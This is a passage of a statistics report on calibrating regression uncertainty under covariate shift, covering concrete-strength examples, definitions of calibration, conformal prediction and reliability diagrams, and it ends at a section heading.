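# Checking the calibration of regression uncertainty under covariate shift

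## Regression forecasts with uncertainty, and how inputs can shift

Regression predicts a real-valued outcome from known inputs. A basic regression model returns a single number for each input. Many models also return a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation or a range, which engineers and forecasters use to decide how much to trust the prediction. The uncertainty is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, if a model assigns a 90% probability to each of many ranges, about 90% of those ranges should contain the outcome.

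People usually check calibration on held-out data from the same dataset as the training data, so the check covers only inputs like those the model was trained on. Once the model is in use, its inputs often follow a different distribution, and some may lie in regions with no training examples. A model that was well calibrated on the held-out data may then be poorly calibrated on the new inputs, and the outcomes needed to check this are often missing.

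Concrete is a simple case because it gains strength as it cures, and builders care about its strength long after the first tests. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) holds 1,030 records with eight inputs: the amounts of seven ingredients in kilograms per cubic metre, and the age of the specimen, from 1 to 365 days. The outcome is compressive strength in megapascals (MPa). *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports results for models trained on specimens up to 28 days old and tested on the 281 older ones. An engineer who approves a mix for long-term use based on early tests faces the same shift.

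### Distributions, intervals and coverage

For an input x (here, a mix and an age), a model that estimates uncertainty gives a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the outcome. Its cumulative form, F_x(y), is the probability the model assigns to an outcome of y or less. Many models use a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and output its mean and standard deviation. The mean serves as the prediction and the standard deviation as its uncertainty (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

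The quantile at level p is the smallest value y at which F_x(y) reaches p, so the 50% quantile is the median. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval, and the interval's nominal level is the probability the model assigns to the outcome falling inside it. The interval from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile has a nominal level of 95%. For a Gaussian distribution, this interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If a model's forecast for a mix is Gaussian with a mean of 40 MPa and a standard deviation of 5 MPa, its 95% interval runs from 30.2 to 49.8 MPa.

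Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If 100 specimens have 95% intervals and only 70 of the measured strengths fall inside, coverage is 70% and the model is overconfident, because its intervals are too narrow for their nominal level. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives an example of a time-series forecast whose 90% interval misses most of the observed points. Intervals can also be too wide, so that they cover outcomes more often than their nominal level.

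Coverage is the fraction of outcomes in a set that fall inside their intervals, so it depends on which cases the set contains. For example, if a model's 95% intervals cover 98% of young concrete specimens and 60% of old ones, its coverage is 94.2% on a test set where one specimen in ten is old, which is close to the 95% target. On a set with equal numbers of each, coverage is 79%, even though the model is the same and concrete of a given age behaves the same way.

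### Noise in the outcome and uncertainty about the model

Two specimens of the same mix and age rarely fail at exactly the same load. This scatter is noise in the outcome, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data do not reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a person measuring a table with a ruler, whose readings keep varying no matter how many times they repeat the measurement. Uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited knowledge of how strength depends on the inputs, and further tests can reduce it.

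The law of total variance separates the two. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D for the training data, which leave some values of θ more plausible than others. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the variance of the outcome at input x as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathrm{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big) + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathrm{E}(y \mid x, \theta)\big).$$

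The first term is the noise variance that each candidate model predicts, averaged over the candidates. The second is the variance of the candidates' mean predictions. Suppose two candidates are equally plausible given the data. For a specimen at 180 days, one predicts 50 MPa and the other 60 MPa, each with a noise standard deviation of 4 MPa. The first term is 16 and the second is 25, so the total variance is 41 and the standard deviation is about 6.4 MPa. Using only the first term would give a standard deviation of 4 MPa and an interval that is far too narrow.

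Missing data should increase only the model term. Where the training set holds many specimens, candidate models that fit them must give similar predictions, so the spread among candidates is small. Beyond 28 days, candidates that fit the early tests equally well can disagree, since one curve may level off while another keeps climbing. The noise at 180 days may be larger or smaller than at 28 because scatter can vary with the input, but the lack of tests at that age doesn't affect it.

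Uncertainty should behave this way, but a given model's estimate may not. The variance formula measures only disagreement among the candidates. If every candidate is a straight line in age but the strength of real concrete levels off, they can all agree on a wrong answer, and more early specimens will not correct it. The split between noise and model uncertainty also depends on the model. Scatter caused by, say, curing temperature is noise for a model without that input, while a model that includes it could predict part of the scatter. Haußmann and colleagues note that most procedures for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data from the training distribution, so whether the reported uncertainty rises outside it depends on the method.

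The common model families differ mainly in which of the two terms they estimate, as Lawal and colleagues describe:

- A Gaussian process places a probability distribution over possible functions, and its interval combines uncertainty about the function with noise.
- A deep ensemble trains several neural networks from different random starting points, each with a mean and a variance as output, and adds the spread of the means to the average variance.
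- A quantile model fits the ends of the interval directly, for example the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, and so describes noise alone.
- Tree models divide the inputs into small regions and take either quantiles or a mean and standard deviation from the training outcomes there.

### Covariate shift, extrapolation and conditional shift

Let P_X be the training distribution, that is, the distribution of inputs the model learned from, and Q_X the shifted distribution on which people use it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define covariate shift by

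$$(x, y)_{\text{training}} \sim P_X \times P_{Y \mid X}, \qquad (x, y)_{\text{use}} \sim Q_X \times P_{Y \mid X}.$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while P_{Y|X}, the distribution of the outcome given the input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the natural assumption where the inputs cause the outcome. For example, the mix and age of concrete determine its strength, up to noise, and ordering older or richer concrete does not change that relation. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, uses "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not P_{Y|X} stays fixed. This report uses the stricter meaning.

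In an overlapping shift, every new input could also have occurred in training, though perhaps rarely. Formally, any set of inputs with probability zero under P_X must also have probability zero under Q_X, a condition called absolute continuity. Lawal and colleagues created such a shift in concrete data by assigning each specimen to the training set with a probability that falls as age rises. A specimen one standard deviation below the average log age has an 82% chance of entering the training set, and a specimen one standard deviation above it has an 18% chance. The remaining specimens form the shifted set, which is older on the whole, but both sets span all ages.

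An analyst can use labelled training data, meaning inputs with known outcomes, to check calibration under this kind of shift. The training collection includes some old specimens, and the analyst can give them extra weight according to the density ratio, which is how much more likely an input is under Q_X than under P_X. In this construction the ratio rises exponentially with standardised log age but stays finite. However, the result may depend on a few heavily weighted specimens.

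Extrapolation is prediction at inputs where the training distribution has no mass. One example is predicting strength at 180 days after training on specimens up to 28 days old. Others are predicting inside a gap in the training data, or for a combination of ingredients that never occurred in training even though each amount is within its usual range. The density ratio is not finite at such inputs, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing specimens.

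Extrapolation also undermines the definition of covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a training distribution fixes the distribution of the outcome given the input only where the training inputs have probability. On a region of probability zero, any conditional distribution is consistent with the training distribution. For example, concrete older than 28 days might follow the curve that the early tests suggest, or a slow chemical reaction might begin to weaken it after a month. Both possibilities produce the same early data, so labelled data from the training range cannot show whether the relation stays the same at later ages. Only physical knowledge or tests of older specimens can do that.

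Conditional shift is a change in P_{Y|X}, so it is not covariate shift. Lawal and colleagues give an example from a low-cost air-quality sensor on a city road in Italy. A certified analyser beside it measured the true carbon monoxide concentration. The researchers trained on the months before December 2004 and tested on the months after. Almost all the later inputs lay within the earlier range on each feature, but winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor changed the relation between its signals and the gas concentration. Weighting the earlier data by the density ratio cannot correct for this change, because the weights adjust only for how often each input occurs. Detecting the change requires outcomes from the new period, because the later inputs can look similar to the earlier ones even when their relation to the outcome has changed.

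### Recalibration and the assumption behind it

The usual remedy for poor calibration is recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's uncertainty using labelled data held out from training. Two forms of recalibration matter for checking because both rely on the held-out data to represent future cases.

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrate a whole predictive distribution. For each held-out case they compute the probability integral transform (PIT) value F_x(y), which is the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the observed one. The share of held-out cases with a PIT value of p or less estimates how often outcomes fall at or below the model's p quantile. They then use isotonic regression, which requires only that the fitted curve never decrease, to fit a function R from stated levels to observed frequencies, and they replace F_x(y) with R(F_x(y)). If only 80 of 100 outcomes lie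 below their predicted 95% quantiles, R maps 0.95 to 0.80, and the value labeled the 95% quantile becomes the 80% quantile. The new 95% quantile is at the higher stated level that R maps to 0.95. R depends only on the stated level, so it applies the same correction to young and old specimens.

Split conformal prediction starts from any model that predicts a number and builds an interval from held-out errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the basic version:

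1. Fit the model on one part of the labelled data.
2. On the other part, with n cases, compute the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the errors. For a nominal level of 1 − α, take the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new input, return the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 held-out specimens and a nominal level of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 8 MPa, every interval extends 8 MPa on each side of the prediction. Other versions let the width vary with the input. One starts with a quantile model's interval and moves both ends outward by a quantile of the held-out misses, or inward if the interval was too wide.

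The interval has 90% coverage because, before anyone measures the new specimen, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Tibshirani and colleagues state the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no errors tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A bad model still gets valid coverage, but its intervals are wide. The guarantee is an average over inputs and over draws of the held-out data, so coverage at a particular age may be lower.

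In *Modular Conformal Calibration*, Marx, Zhao and colleagues (2022) show that isotonic recalibration and conformal intervals are cases of one procedure. Both score each held-out case by where its outcome lies relative to the prediction, then turn the ranks of those scores into probabilities. Both therefore need a new case's score to behave as if it came from the same distribution as the held-out scores.

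This condition is called exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order, as it is for independent draws from a single distribution. Under covariate shift, the held-out cases come from P_X and the new case from Q_X, so exchangeability fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the problem with two groups of inputs, one with small errors and one with large. If the small-error group is more common in the held-out data than in use, q is too low and the intervals cover too few outcomes. Weighted conformal prediction weights each held-out error by the density ratio, which restores the guarantee for an overlapping shift when the ratio is known.

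The engineer with only early tests has held-out errors only from specimens aged 28 days or less. Split conformal prediction with a constant width would attach the same 8 MPa to a prediction at 180 days, regardless of the actual error at that age.

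## What it means for a regression forecast to be calibrated

Whether a forecast's probabilities match observed frequencies depends on which cases are counted. An engineer could count all the concrete specimens in a test set, only those that share a forecast, or only those of one mix and age. Each choice gives a different definition of calibration, and covariate shift affects calibration less under some of these definitions than under others.

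### Average calibration and PIT values

The most widely used definition counts over the whole test set. Let F_X be the predictive distribution for a randomly drawn input X, and let Y be its outcome. The model has average calibration if

$$P\big(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for every level } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where F_X^{-1}(p) is the forecast's p quantile. One outcome in ten then lies at or below its 10% quantile, half lie at or below their medians, and the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile has 90% coverage. The condition covers every level because, as Haußmann and colleagues note, a model can have correct coverage at one nominal level and be miscalibrated at others.

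A forecast is calibrated on average exactly when its PIT values F_X(Y) are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because an outcome lies at or below its p quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most p. With a Gaussian forecast of mean 40 MPa and standard deviation 5 MPa, a specimen that fails at 45 MPa has a PIT value of 0.84, and one that fails at 30 MPa has a PIT value of 0.02. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, describe the usual departures from uniformity. PIT values cluster near both 0 and 1 when the predicted distributions are too narrow, near the middle when they are too wide, and near one end when the predictions are systematically too high or too low.

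A. Philip Dawid suggested this criterion, which statisticians call probabilistic calibration, in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Some writers call it quantile calibration, but Gneiting and Resin (2022) use that name for a stricter condition in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*.

### The ideal and the climatological forecaster

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows with a simulation that very different forecasts can have uniform PIT values. At each of 10,000 steps, the simulation draws a state μ from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then an outcome from N(μ,1). In weather forecasting, the state would be the latest observable condition of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster sees the state and issues N(μ,1), the distribution that generates the outcome. The climatological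 forecaster ignores the state and always issues N(0,2), the long-run distribution of outcomes. Its variance is the variance of the state plus that of the outcome around the state.

Both forecasters have uniform PIT values, but only the ideal forecaster's are uniform at each state. Its PIT value is Φ(Y − μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and Y − μ is standard normal at every state. The climatological forecaster's PIT value is Φ(Y/√2), which is uniform only when all states are pooled, because Y then follows N(0,2). The ideal 90% interval is μ ± 1.645, and the climatological one is ±1.645√2, or about ±2.33, at every step. The ideal forecaster is sharper, but PIT values do not measure sharpness.

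### Stricter definitions

Marginal calibration requires the average forecast to match the overall distribution of outcomes, so that E[F_X(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every value y. For example, if a model assigns an average probability of 20% to strengths below 25 MPa, then 20% of specimens should be that weak.

Auto-calibration conditions on the forecast itself:

$$P(Y \le y \mid F) = F(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

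Among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution, so a user can take each forecast at face value.

Calibration at every input conditions on the input:

$$P\big(Y \le F_x^{-1}(p) \mid X = x\big) = p \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } p.$$

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, use the term individual calibration for calibration at every single input. They point out that a model with one fixed distribution per input can satisfy it only if that distribution is the true distribution of the outcome given the input. Group calibration is a compromise that requires average calibration within each of several groups of inputs chosen in advance.

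Calibration at every input implies auto-calibration, because a forecast that matches the outcome's distribution given some information also matches it given the forecast alone. Gneiting and Resin prove that auto-calibration implies both average and marginal calibration. Four example forecasters show that none of these implications holds in reverse. In each example, the state μ follows N(0,1) and, given μ, the outcome follows N(μ,1).

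| Forecaster | Average | Marginal | Auto | At every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: N(μ,1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological: N(0,2) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unfocused: equal mixture of N(μ,1) and N(μ+τ,1), with τ = 1 or −1 by coin toss | yes | no | no | no |
| Lopsided: N(μ,1) with extra weight on one side of μ, the side chosen by coin toss | no | yes | no | no |

The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated because it always issues the same distribution and the outcomes as a whole follow it, even though that distribution is wrong at each individual state.

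The unfocused forecaster has average calibration because its two kinds of error cancel. When τ is 1, the forecast's p quantile is μ + q for some number q. When τ is −1, the whole forecast sits one unit lower, so its p quantile is μ + q − 1. The outcome falls at or below these two quantiles with probabilities Φ(q) and Φ(q − 1). The average of the two probabilities is the value of the forecast's distribution function at its p quantile, which is p. Marginal calibration fails, however, because the average of its forecast distributions has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2.

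The lopsided forecaster has the opposite fault. Suppose it multiplies the density of N(μ,1) by 1.7 on one side of μ and by 0.3 on the other, choosing the side at random with equal probability each time. The two versions average to N(μ,1), so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. But 29% of the PIT values are 0.15 or less, whereas probabilistic calibration requires 15%.

Average and marginal calibration together still fall short of auto-calibration. Gneiting and Resin prove this with a forecaster that divides the range of outcomes into three intervals of equal length and issues three forecasts equally often:

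| Stated probabilities of the three intervals | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Averaged over the three forecasts, the stated and true probabilities of each interval are both one third, and the probability integral transform (PIT) values are exactly uniform. Yet when the forecaster gives the middle interval a probability of 50%, the outcome falls there 80% of the time.

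Quantile calibration, in Gneiting and Resin's sense, requires that among all cases whose forecasts have the same p quantile, a share p of the outcomes lie at or below it. Threshold calibration requires that among all cases whose forecasts give the same probability of an outcome at or below a given value, the share of such outcomes equals that probability. The two conditions are equivalent when the forecasts come from a countable collection of continuous, strictly increasing distributions on a common range. In that case, they follow from auto-calibration and imply both average and marginal calibration.

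### What a shift in the state does

Now let the state follow N(2,1) instead of N(0,1), while the outcome given the state still follows N(μ,1). This is a covariate shift with the state as the input. In the weather example, the atmosphere is in warm states more often, but each state leads to the same distribution of weather as before.

For the ideal forecaster, Y − μ is still standard normal at each state, so the PIT values are still uniform and the interval μ ± 1.645 still covers 90% of outcomes.

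The climatological forecaster still issues N(0,2), but the outcomes now follow N(2,2). The coverage of its 90% interval is

$$P(-2.33 \le Y \le 2.33) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33 - 2}{\sqrt 2}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2.33 - 2}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx \Phi(0.23) - \Phi(-3.06) \approx 0.591 - 0.001 = 0.59.$$

Coverage falls from 90% to 59%, and almost all the misses lie above the interval. The share of outcomes at or below the stated p-quantile is Φ(Φ^{-1}(p) − √2). Only 8% of outcomes lie below the stated median, and 41% have a PIT value above 0.95. Marginal calibration and auto-calibration also fail, because the single distribution the forecaster issues no longer matches the outcomes.

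Other shifts affect coverage differently. If the state stays centred on 0 but its variance rises to 4, the climatological interval covers 70% of outcomes. If the variance falls to 0.25, the interval covers 96% and is too wide. Uniform PIT values on the original data are consistent with all of these results, so we cannot use them to predict how far, or in which direction, coverage will move.

### Why averages depend on the inputs

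The same reasoning applies to any model. Let c(x,p) be the probability that the outcome at input x lies at or below the forecast's p quantile:

$$c(x,p) = P\big(Y \le F_x^{-1}(p) \mid X = x\big).$$

Calibration at every input means c(x,p) = p for all x and p. A test set from the training distribution P_X shows only the average

$$C_P(p) = \int c(x,p)\, dP_X(x),$$

and average calibration means C_P(p) = p. The curve c depends on two things, the model and the distribution of the outcome given the input. Covariate shift changes neither of them. The observed curve on the shifted distribution Q_X is therefore

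$$C_Q(p) = \int c(x,p)\, dQ_X(x),$$

which is an average of the same values with different weights. If c(x,p) equals p at every input, the weights make no difference and C_Q(p) is also p. If c(x,p) is above p at some inputs and below it at others, the original weights may balance the errors and the new weights may not.

For the climatological forecaster, c(μ,p) = Φ(√2 Φ^{-1}(p) − μ). The coverage of its 90% interval at a given state is c(μ,0.95) − c(μ,0.05), which is 98% at μ = 0, 91% at μ = 1, 63% at μ = 2 and 25% at μ = 3. In the original distribution, states near 0 are common and extreme states are rare, so the high coverage near 0 offsets the low coverage at the extremes and the average is 90%. After the shift, most states are above 1, so the average falls below 90%.

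Training can make coverage even more uneven. Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, consider an input spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome spread evenly between 0 and x. A method that chooses the lowest upper bound that covers 90% of outcomes on average sets the bound at x for inputs up to 0.9 and at 0 for the rest. Coverage is 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which averages to 90%. If the inputs all shift above 0.9, coverage falls to 0%.

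The size of the change also has a simple form. For an overlapping shift with density ratio w(x),

$$C_Q(p) - C_P(p) = \mathrm{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\, c(X,p)\big).$$

A shift changes average calibration only if it favours inputs where c tends to be higher or lower than usual. For example, suppose a concrete model's errors depend on age but not on cement content. If new orders have more cement but the same spread of ages, the model's average calibration does not change.

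Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, state the general result for prediction intervals. Coverage equals the nominal level at every input if and only if

$$\mathrm{E}\big[f(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in \hat C(X)\} - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f,$$

where Ĉ(X) is the interval, 1 − α is its nominal level, and the indicator is 1 when the outcome falls inside and 0 otherwise. A non-negative f is a reweighting of the inputs, so each overlapping shift corresponds to some f. Correct coverage at every input and correct average coverage under every overlapping shift are therefore the same requirement.

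The equivalence does not extend to extrapolation. Formal definitions often require correct coverage only at "almost every" input under the training distribution. If all the training specimens were 28 days old or younger, a forecast can meet such a definition and still have the wrong coverage for 180-day concrete. Calibration at every input holds under extrapolation only if "every input" includes the inputs on which people will use the model.

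Zhao and colleagues give an example in which people cause the shift. A bank forecasts each applicant's creditworthiness and uses the forecast to approve or deny a loan. With average calibration, at most 25% of its approvals go to unqualified customers if applicants come from the original distribution. If the only applicants are customers whom the bank would wrongly approve, it loses 3 units on each. In their simulation, customers applied when they expected to gain from the bank's errors. The bank then earned more with forecasters trained for individual calibration than with standard ones, but when applicants were random, it earned more with the standard ones. Calibration at every input protects the bank when people decide whether to apply based on features the bank can see. If applicants with identical features apply because they privately know they will default, the shift is conditional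 instead.

### Why finite data cannot establish calibration at every input

A model calibrated at every input would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, but no finite data set can confirm such calibration without further assumptions. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any model that predicts one fixed distribution per input, when each exact input has probability zero, as with a continuous variable. For any test of calibration and any data distribution, there is another distribution under which the test accepts the model at least as often, although the model is badly miscalibrated at essentially every input.

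Calibration at an individual input is hard to check because each input usually appears only once. A test set may contain one specimen aged 63.2 days with a given mix, and we cannot tell from its one measured strength how strengths vary at that exact input. The data fit equally well if strength varies smoothly with the mix and age, with a scatter of 5 MPa, or if it has no scatter and is an extremely jagged function of the inputs. In the second case, the PIT value at each input is a fixed number u, when it should be uniformly distributed. Zhao and colleagues measure miscalibration by the area between the distribution function of the PIT values and that of a uniform variable. For a fixed u, this area is (u² + (1 − u)²)/2, which is at least 1/4, the threshold in their theorem.

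A forecast can have correct coverage overall without having it at every input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's 95% ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that any method guaranteeing correct coverage at every input, for every possible data distribution, gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero on its own.

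Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof for outcomes within a finite range. They pick one input x₀ and change the outcome's distribution only there, to uniform over the whole range. The training data almost surely contain no case at exactly x₀, so the set the method returns there has the same distribution as before. To cover a uniform outcome with probability 1 − α, the set must take up at least a share 1 − α of the range on average. If concrete strengths could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 MPa, a 90% set would have an average length of at least 90 MPa. A method that returned the whole range nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise would achieve the same coverage with an average length of 90 MPa.

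Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals with 99.5% average coverage achieve this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of it. They prove that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than this crude solution. Coverage can still be guaranteed for groups or reweightings named in advance. For a fixed list, Gibbs and colleagues construct intervals with exact coverage on each, using some randomisation.

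These results assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the input, and assumptions can remove the obstacle. If the mean is a linear function of the inputs and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the textbook interval for least-squares regression has exact coverage at every x. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas use it as their contrasting case. Its half-width is

$$t \, \hat\sigma \sqrt{1 + x^\top (\mathsf{X}^\top \mathsf{X})^{-1} x},$$

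where σ̂ is the estimated noise, 𝖷 is the matrix of training inputs, and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. The second term under the root grows as x moves away from the training inputs, and the interval widens at the right rate even far outside their range. All of this depends on the relation staying linear out there, which the training data cannot confirm.

A weaker assumption is that quantiles change gradually, by at most L units for each unit of distance between inputs. Under this and some milder conditions, Liu and colleagues show that averaging over nearby cases recovers the true quantile at each input. The expected squared error shrinks like n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of cases and d the number of input variables. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data with one input variable and 32 times as much with eight, as in the concrete data. They note that this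 does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because their result concerns a typical error that shrinks with more data, not a guarantee for every distribution. Outside the training range, there are no nearby cases to average over. If strength quantiles could change by up to 0.1 MPa per day, tests at 28 days would leave each 180-day quantile uncertain by about 15 MPa in either direction.

Randomised forecasts also avoid the obstacle, and Zhao and colleagues train their models to produce them. Such a model satisfies the condition at each input when the average includes its own random draws. For example, the unfocused forecaster's PIT values are uniform over the coin toss at any fixed state, so they stay uniform however the states shift. But each forecast it issues is still off-centre and too wide.

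Data can still reveal inputs where coverage is wrong. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can beat the constant answer "90%". If one beats it on fresh data, coverage must differ from 90% somewhere. If none does, either coverage is correct or the classifiers were too weak or had too few cases to find the fault. The check can therefore disprove that a forecast is calibrated at every input but never prove it, and it can only find faults where outcomes are available.

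### Judging forecasts with or without their inputs

Gneiting and Resin deliberately define calibration without mentioning inputs, following Dawid's prequential principle that an evaluation should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, distinguish two versions of this principle. The weak version excludes from the evaluation criterion anything about the forecaster's strategy, such as what they would have forecast if earlier outcomes had been different. The strong version requires statistical conclusions drawn from the criterion, such as significance levels, to hold at least approximately, whatever process produced the forecasts and outcomes.

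The principle makes it possible to compare forecasters that use different information. A weather office may want to compare a physical simulation, a neural network and an experienced forecaster who cannot fully explain a judgement. They have no common input on which to condition, but anyone can compare their forecasts with the weather. Calibration at every input also depends on which variables count as inputs. A concrete model that does not use curing temperature can be calibrated at every combination of mix and age and still be wrong at each temperature. The climatological forecaster uses no inputs, and its forecast is exactly right given the information it uses.

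A forecaster that ignores the inputs can be calibrated on the original data and still fail under covariate shift. On the original data, the outcomes really are random draws from the climatological forecaster's N(0,2) forecast, so no fair test based on forecast and outcome pairs alone would detect a problem, however many pairs there were. An evaluator who also uses the state can see that the PIT values tend to be low when the state is low and high when it is high, which is evidence that the forecaster will fail when the state shifts. With outcomes from the shifted distribution, the pairs are enough to reveal the failure, since 41% of the PIT values exceed 0.95. The prequential approach, which uses only these pairs, can therefore assess forecasts already made but cannot predict how the model will perform when the mix of inputs changes.

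The weak principle also allows some use of inputs. Dawid and Vovk allow evaluators to check calibration on a subsequence of cases, as long as they choose each case before its outcome is known. In their sequential setting, that choice depends on earlier outcomes. Selecting specimens by age is similar, because the age is known before the test. It does not strictly follow the weak principle, because it uses information beyond the forecasts and outcomes, but it still ignores how the model works. Dawid had also shown that two sequences of forecasts that are both calibrated on enough subsequences must eventually agree. Similarly, the only forecast calibrated at every input is the true distribution.

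Dawid does not treat the principle as strict, calling it "a rather vague principle" and more of a meta-principle in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023). Gneiting and Resin acknowledge that adding inputs becomes critical in some studies, including studies of fairness and those that divide cases into strata. Inputs are also critical under covariate shift, because the shift's effect on average calibration depends entirely on how c(x,p) varies with the input. Someone checking a model before a shift therefore needs the input alongside each forecast and outcome, to group the cases or reweight them.

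## Reliability diagrams for quantiles and intervals

To check average calibration, an analyst can draw a reliability diagram, which plots stated quantile levels against the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantiles. If the test cases come from the shifted distribution, the curve estimates C_Q(p). If they are held-out cases from the training distribution, it estimates C_P(p), and adding more of them makes that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to C_Q(p).

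### Building the quantile diagram

The version common in machine learning comes from Kuleshov and colleagues, who adapted it from the diagrams for classifiers. It takes four steps:

1. For each of n test cases, compute the PIT value F_x(y).
2. Choose some levels p_1 < p_2 < … < p_m, for example 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
3. At each level, find the share of cases whose PIT value is at most p_j:

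$$\hat p_j = \frac{|\{i : F_{x_i}(y_i) \le p_j\}|}{n}.$$

4. Plot the points (p_j, p̂_j) beside the diagonal, where stated and observed levels agree.

Suppose ten old concrete specimens have PIT values of 0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. Two of the values are at most 0.1, five are at most 0.5 and seven are at most 0.9, so the diagram passes through (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7).

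Kuleshov and colleagues advise using test cases that are in neither the training data nor the recalibration data. If an ensemble gives only a set of simulated outcomes rather than a full distribution, the share of them at or below the real outcome can stand in for F_x(y). A quantile model that outputs only the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles gives two points on the diagram.

The levels are the points at which we evaluate the curve, so adding more levels does not change its shape. With every level included, the curve is the cumulative distribution of the PIT values. Statisticians drew this plot long before machine learning researchers did, and Gneiting and colleagues list users going back to 1970.

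### The PIT histogram

In 1998, Francis Diebold and coauthors proposed another way to display the same values, the PIT histogram. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and shows how many PIT values fall in each. The share of values in a bin equals the rise of the quantile curve across that bin, so a flat histogram corresponds to a curve on the diagonal.

A U-shaped PIT histogram (distributions too narrow) corresponds to a reliability curve that runs above the diagonal at low quantile levels and below it at high ones. If the histogram has a hump in the middle (distributions too wide), the curve runs below the diagonal at low levels and above it at high ones. If the histogram slopes one way (biased predictions), the curve stays on one side of the diagonal.

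Gneiting and colleagues recommend the cumulative curve for small samples with large calibration errors, and the histogram for large samples with small ones. With 50 cases and ten bins, even a calibrated forecast gives an uneven histogram, because each bin holds about five cases, give or take two. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 20 bins, the middle 18 contain exactly the cases that fall inside their central 90% intervals.

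### The interval diagram

The interval diagram replaces quantiles with central intervals, which leave out equal probability on each side. The central interval with nominal level ρ runs from the (1 − ρ)/2 quantile to the (1 + ρ)/2 quantile. It contains the outcome when the PIT value lies between those two levels, so its coverage is a difference between two heights of the quantile curve Ĉ:

$$\text{coverage}(\rho) = \hat C\!\left(\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}\right) - \hat C\!\left(\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}\right).$$

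Six of the ten specimens above have PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95, so the 90% intervals cover 60% of the specimens. An analyst can always compute the interval diagram from the quantile diagram but not the reverse, because the subtraction loses the information about whether the misses fell above or below the interval.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses intervals because the resulting diagram can be read like a classifier's reliability diagram. On an interval diagram, an overconfident model's curve lies below the diagonal at every level. On a quantile diagram, the same model's curve lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so readers used to classifiers can easily misread it.

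### Two distortions compared

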